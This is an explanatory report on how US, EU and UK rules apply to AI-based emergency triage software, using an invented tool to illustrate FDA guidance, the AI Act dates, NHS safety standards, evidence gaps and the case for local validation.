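The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, but a supplier that ignores it takes a risk.

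The invented tool probably meets the conditions on inputs. Under the guidance, routine vital signs from a single visit to the nurse generally don't form a "pattern". That could change if the supplier adds a feature that rechecks waiting patients every hour. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings, partly because repeated readings form a pattern.

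The tool's single recommended level is more of a problem, because the FDA does not count a specific diagnostic or treatment instruction as a recommendation. Since January, however, the agency has said it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. It now treats some risk scores the same way. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* notes that the 2022 guidance ruled out the exemption for software that produced a risk score.

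Neither concession helps much when the decision is urgent. The FDA says that someone making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. The leniency can apply to software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance similarly distinguishes advice on chronic back pain from advice on acute back pain after an injury.

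The January revision changed very little for triage tools, although some early commentary made it sound more generous. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reported that the FDA had stopped counting urgency against software under the condition on recommendations, and concluded that more software would escape regulation. But urgency still counts under the condition on independent review, and software has to meet both conditions.

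A triage nurse has three to five minutes for the whole assessment, so the hypothetical tool is probably a device. The FDA treats its closest examples as devices: software that alerts staff to a possible stroke or sepsis, and an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre.

The answer is uncertain because none of the examples is a general triage scale. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency official Aneesh Deoras said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that some predictions about the next 24 hours could still qualify for the exemption. His remarks give a supplier some basis for arguing that the choice between levels 4 and 5 isn't urgent, but the argument is weak if the tool also separates level 2 from level 3, because the nurse can't know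 in advance which patients are urgent.

Deoras also said that a tool built on a large language model can qualify if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, though a fluent explanation may not be enough. The guidance recommends that the supplier describe the data behind the tool, its validation results and any missing inputs for the patient. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The task isn't urgent and the developers trained the software on 100,000 cases, but the software is still a device because doctors can't see which inputs it used or which of them mattered.

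The exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that advises patients meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

If a supplier tells a hospital that its tool is "only decision support", the hospital should ask whether the FDA has authorised it. If not, the hospital should ask the supplier to explain in writing how the tool meets each of the four conditions for exemption. If the tool is exempt, the FDA has not reviewed any evidence about it.

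### What the FDA asks for before sale

Most AI devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If no earlier product is similar enough, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can ask the FDA to create a new category through a route called De Novo. Neither route automatically requires a trial on live patients.

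The most specific US rules on triage software apply to radiology. In February 2018, the FDA created a category for software that analyses scans and notifies clinicians about urgent ones, which it later added to its regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080 (FDA, 2020). According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, the software may not mark a location on the original image or remove cases from the reading queue, so ordinary reading remains the default for every case.

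To sell such software, the maker has to:

- specify the test protocol and data in advance
- show that the software will provide "effective triage", for example by shortening the time to review
- test enough cases from important groups of patients and types of scanner to give a confidence interval for each
- publish the results in the labelling, together with the situations in which the software may fail.

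These requirements go beyond a single accuracy figure, but a maker can meet them without showing that any patient fared better. The regulation's example of effective triage is a shorter time to review the prioritised images, with no mention of the scans that wait longer as a result. Moving a scan up the list also doesn't necessarily improve the patient's care, as the LungIMPACT trial found with chest X-rays.

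The invented tool doesn't read images, so this regulation wouldn't apply to it. A hospital can still use the list above when asking a supplier for evidence.

In October 2025, the software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software, from 510(k) premarket review. The exemption would have let a company that already had clearance for a similar product sell new ones without review, in return for monitoring, transparency and training. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that regulation is holding the technology back, citing a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks.

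The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) replied that the exemption would let new products into clinics without review, including ones with new designs and data sources. It also pointed out that prospective trials are still scarce and that developers have trained most imaging models only on retrospective data.

The FDA refused the petition to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review on 1 April 2026. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026). Products were already reaching the market under the existing process. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025.

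### Updates and generative AI in the US

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since AI models change often, the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

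Suppose the supplier of the invented tool plans to retrain it every year on newer visits. The plan might require each new version to find at least 90% of level 1 and 2 patients in a fixed test set. Changing the tool to read free text would fall outside that plan and could need another review. A change within the plan only has to pass the supplier's test, so the hospital still has to check that the new version works with its own data feed and patients.

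In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, which does not create legal duties, on the whole life cycle of AI devices. It recommends that makers describe their training and test data, report performance by patient group, explain how people will use the output and, where appropriate, submit a monitoring plan.

Mondaq reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The decision support guidance issued later that month still refers makers to the international document of the same name.

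Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that proposes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests outside the clinic, then undergo clinical confirmation. This resembles the move from written cases to real patients, although the paper doesn't settle how demanding the clinical confirmation would be. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that makers might also have to monitor the underlying language model, which often belongs to another company. The discussion paper sets no requirements and is open for comment until 19 October 2026.

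### What US hospitals must do themselves

Once a device is on sale, its maker must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. The FDA's product database lists radiology triage software as ineligible for summary reporting of malfunctions, so makers must report them individually. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, and must tell the maker about serious injuries.

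These reports depend on somebody suspecting the device. If a nurse accepts the device's wrong recommendation of level 3 and the patient collapses two hours later, the case may look like an ordinary triage error. Nobody will report the device unless the hospital has logged its recommendation and someone checks the log.

The FDA knows that this system has gaps. On 30 September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. It asked which measures and data sources work, what should trigger a response when performance falls, and how clinicians' behaviour affects the results. The request created no new duties for makers or hospitals.

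No general federal rule requires a hospital to measure a triage tool's accuracy on its own patients before using it. A 2024 federal rule does require hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The most direct US advice on local testing is voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on responsible use. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they tested it on patients similar to the hospital's own, and to validate and monitor the tool locally according to risk. It also encourages confidential reporting of AI safety events. A hospital can't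 lose its accreditation just for ignoring the guidance. A board that wants local evidence can still cite the guidance in negotiations with a supplier, who may otherwise refuse access to the data needed for a silent trial.

### The EU's medical device rules

The EU applies two laws to the invented tool. The older one, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, prediction, prognosis or treatment. Unlike US law, it has no exemption for decision support that a professional can review.

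In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read strictly, this rule would put a triage tool in class III if its errors could leave a critically ill patient in the waiting room. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision, so class IIb is more likely for software that helps a nurse sort patients. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the maker's evidence before the software is sold.

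That evidence takes the form of a clinical evaluation. For software, EU guidance divides it into three parts:

| Part | Question | For the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Does the output relate to the patient's condition? | Do patients at the more urgent levels really need faster care? |
| Technical performance | Does the software process its inputs accurately and reliably? | Does the same record always produce the right level? |
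| Clinical performance | Does the output help in the intended patients and setting? | Does it identify urgent patients when triage nurses use it? |

The maker has to justify how much clinical evidence is enough. It can often use data from past patients, so a certificate doesn't mean that anyone has compared care with and without the tool. Class III devices need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions.

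After sale, the maker must continue evaluating the device by following a surveillance plan and collecting further clinical data, or justify not collecting it. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities and, for class IIb and III devices, update a safety report at least once a year. A hospital should ask for the latest findings, since the original evaluation may cover an older version used by other hospitals.

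### Two dates under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III or if it is part of a regulated product that needs outside assessment. Point 5(d) of Annex III includes emergency healthcare patient triage systems, so the invented tool qualifies. It also qualifies as a regulated product because it is a class IIb device.

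A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has given the two routes different dates. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

| Why the system is high-risk | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Its use appears in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| It is, or is part of, a regulated product that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

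COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready. It also gives medical devices as an example of products with the August 2028 date, and a supplier may rely on that. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the date depends on how the Act classifies the system, and a triage device falls under both classifications. On a literal reading, the earlier date applies because triage is on the list.

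A supplier could argue that the product rules should take priority, and no court has ruled on this. The safer plan is to be ready by 2 December 2027, because preparing too early is a much smaller problem than missing the deadline. A hospital should ask the supplier which date it is working towards and put the answer in the contract.

Under the EU AI Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply with the new duties only if its design later changes significantly. An older triage tool that is updated often could lose this exemption. The 2024 text also set a final compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

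Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal that could end the overlap by making the device rules the main framework for medical AI. Until lawmakers adopt something like it, hospitals should plan for both laws.

A supplier might also try to avoid the list by claiming that its system performs only a minor task. The Act excludes some systems of this kind, such as those that improve the result of work a person has already finished, and a company could argue that this covers a tool that checks a triage level after the nurse has entered it. But the exclusion doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated predictions about a person's health, which most triage models make.

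### What the AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

The Act requires the maker to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. The maker must state the level it achieved, and how it measured accuracy, in the instructions for use. The Act's rules on data are more useful to an evaluator, because the training and test data must reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. A maker that tested its tool only in large city hospitals would find it hard to defend selling it to a rural clinic.

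The maker must also design the tool so that staff can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, ignoring or reversing its output, and stopping it safely. The Act mentions the danger of automation bias, but it doesn't require a trial in which the tool gives wrong recommendations. A maker could therefore formally comply with an override button and a page of training material. The kind of simulation described earlier would test whether nurses notice the tool's mistakes.

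The organisation that uses the tool, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own list of duties. A hospital will have to:

- follow the instructions for use
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the tool, and suspend it and inform the maker and the authorities if it may present a risk
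- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell staff before it introduces the tool, and tell patients that it helps to make decisions about them.

Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has to identify who could suffer harm and what the hospital will do if that happens. For a triage tool, it should cover under-triage by age, sex, ethnicity and language.

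None of these duties expressly requires the hospital to measure sensitivity on its own patients. But a hospital would probably struggle to show that its data are suitable without some local testing, and a silent trial would provide much of the evidence. A hospital that skipped the trial might still comply, because the Act doesn't prescribe a method.

Hospitals can also become makers without intending to. If an emergency department tells nurses to use a general-purpose chatbot for triage, it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. Under the Act, the hospital then takes on the maker's duties, including technical documentation, risk management and a formal conformity assessment. The device law has a limited exemption for tools that a hospital makes and uses itself, but the hospital must document their safety and show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

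### The UK's device rules and NHS safety standards

Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The British regulations derive from older EU law, and their classification rules place much decision support software in class I, the lowest-risk class. The maker of a class I device assesses its own evidence and registers the product with the MHRA.

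The same triage tool could therefore need an outside examination in the EU but not in Great Britain. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes. Until that happens, registration is weak evidence of safety, because it doesn't mean the agency has tested the product. Great Britain also accepts many devices with EU certification, so a hospital should ask whether the supplier has a certificate from a notified body and which version of the tool it covers.

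The rules for devices already on sale became stricter on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must now follow a documented surveillance plan and report most serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days. Manufacturers of devices above class I must also write regular safety reports.

The English NHS adds two standards that come closer to a duty of local evaluation than anything in US law. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. The maker and the deployer must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

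For the invented tool, one entry in the hospital's log might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool shows level 3 for a patient who needs level 2 |
| Possible cause | The blood pressure has not yet reached the tool |
| Possible harm | The patient deteriorates in the waiting room |
| Control | The tool gives no level when a vital sign is missing, and the screen tells the nurse why |
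| Evidence that the control works | 200 test records with missing values, then results from the silent trial |
| Owner | Lead triage nurse |

The safety officer rates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, before and after the control. The maker can list the hazard in its own file, but only the hospital can measure how often its blood pressure readings arrive late.

The weakness of DCB0160 is that it doesn't specify how to measure the likelihood of a hazard. One hospital might estimate it from three months of live data and another by asking five people in a meeting, and both could produce a complete safety case. An evaluator should check where each likelihood rating came from, starting with the hazards that lead to under-triage.

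The hospital also has to update its safety case when the system changes, because a safety case for one version doesn't cover the next. The older triage software that gave different priorities to patients with sepsis shows why this is necessary.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, also publishes an evidence standards framework for digital products. The framework groups products by function, and those that guide diagnosis or treatment need stronger evidence. A company should show that its product is effective, provide real-world evidence of the claimed benefits, and agree with the buyer how to track use and performance over time. A product can be sold legally without meeting the framework. But the framework directly addresses a product's benefits, which device registration does not, so it is a good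 basis for an NHS contract.

### How much evidence authorised devices have

Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports on a *PLOS Digital Health* analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers searched for trial registrations and published papers linked to each device.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
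|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed paper from the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation using outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 500 people, and about a quarter enrolled fewer than 100. In an emergency department, a trial of 500 people might include about 15 critical patients. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, and three reported on race or ethnicity.

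The figures probably understate the evidence somewhat. A search based on registrations can miss unregistered studies and trials that refer to a product by an earlier name. The FDA's list also includes software that only improves image quality, and few people would demand a trial measuring deaths for such software. As Shroff points out, missing outcome data doesn't show that the devices don't work. But even if ten times as many devices had outcome evidence, they would still be only about 2% of the total.

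FDA authorisation means that a device met the legal test for its category. It is a good reason to prefer an authorised triage tool over one that lacks required authorisation. It isn't evidence that the tool reduces missed emergencies, so a supplier can't use an authorisation letter to show that it does.

### Should local validation be compulsory?

The argument for requiring hospitals to test each tool on their own patients is that a regulator can't do it for them. For example, no national review could have chosen a single threshold for the Epic sepsis model, because hospitals needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. The FDA cited variable performance when it refused the radiology petition. Voluntary testing also makes patients' protection depend on each hospital's budget, and the hospitals with the fewest specialists may be both the most eager to buy a tool and the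 least likely to check it.

Opponents have a good point about the staff time required. If two nurses each spend three minutes on each of 600 cases from a silent trial, the review takes 60 hours, not counting engineering work or time to settle disagreements. A department with 30 visits a day needs to review as many cases as one with 150, so it spends five times as much staff time per patient.

Small departments also need more time to complete a silent trial. A trial that takes 67 days to include 300 critical patients at a department with 150 visits a day would take 11 months at one with 30 visits a day. A law that let small hospitals stop after 30 critical patients would certify them on very little information.

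Delay can also harm patients. In the TriageGO study, the share of critical patients whom nurses under-triaged fell by 4.3 percentage points after the tool arrived. If the tool caused all of that improvement, a hospital that spent the 67 days on a silent trial would under-triage about 13 critical patients whom the tool would have helped it catch. The trial would protect about as many patients from a tool that raised the under-triage rate by the same amount. The hospital doesn't know before the trial which kind of tool it has, and suppliers' figures have been wrong often enough that waiting two months seems reasonable. Waiting eleven months is much harder to justify for a tool that has already done well in several similar hospitals.

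A hospital that finds it needs a different threshold may also not be legally free to change it. In the EU, a hospital could be treated as the tool's maker if it makes a change that the original maker's assessment didn't foresee. A duty to test locally would therefore achieve little unless suppliers also had to offer a range of approved settings and give hospitals access to the tool's inputs and outputs.

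Much of the disagreement comes from treating local validation as a single task. One part of it, checking the installation, takes little effort, and a hospital can find faults like those in Stanford's silent pilot without waiting for hundreds of critical patients. Every hospital, however small, can replay old records through the live connection, run the tool silently for a few weeks, and count missing inputs and late outputs. It would be reasonable to make these checks compulsory before nurses see any recommendation.

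Measuring how many critical patients the tool misses is the expensive part of evaluating it, and small hospitals shouldn't have to do this alone. Ten departments with 30 visits a day each would see 300 critical patients in about 33 days. They could share one protocol and one panel of reviewers, with the supplier paying and an independent group holding the data. A problem at one site might still not show in the pooled figure, so each hospital would need to check that its patients and records resemble the others' and review its own missed cases. A regulator could require this for tools that assign triage levels and ask for much less from software that only tidies up triage notes.
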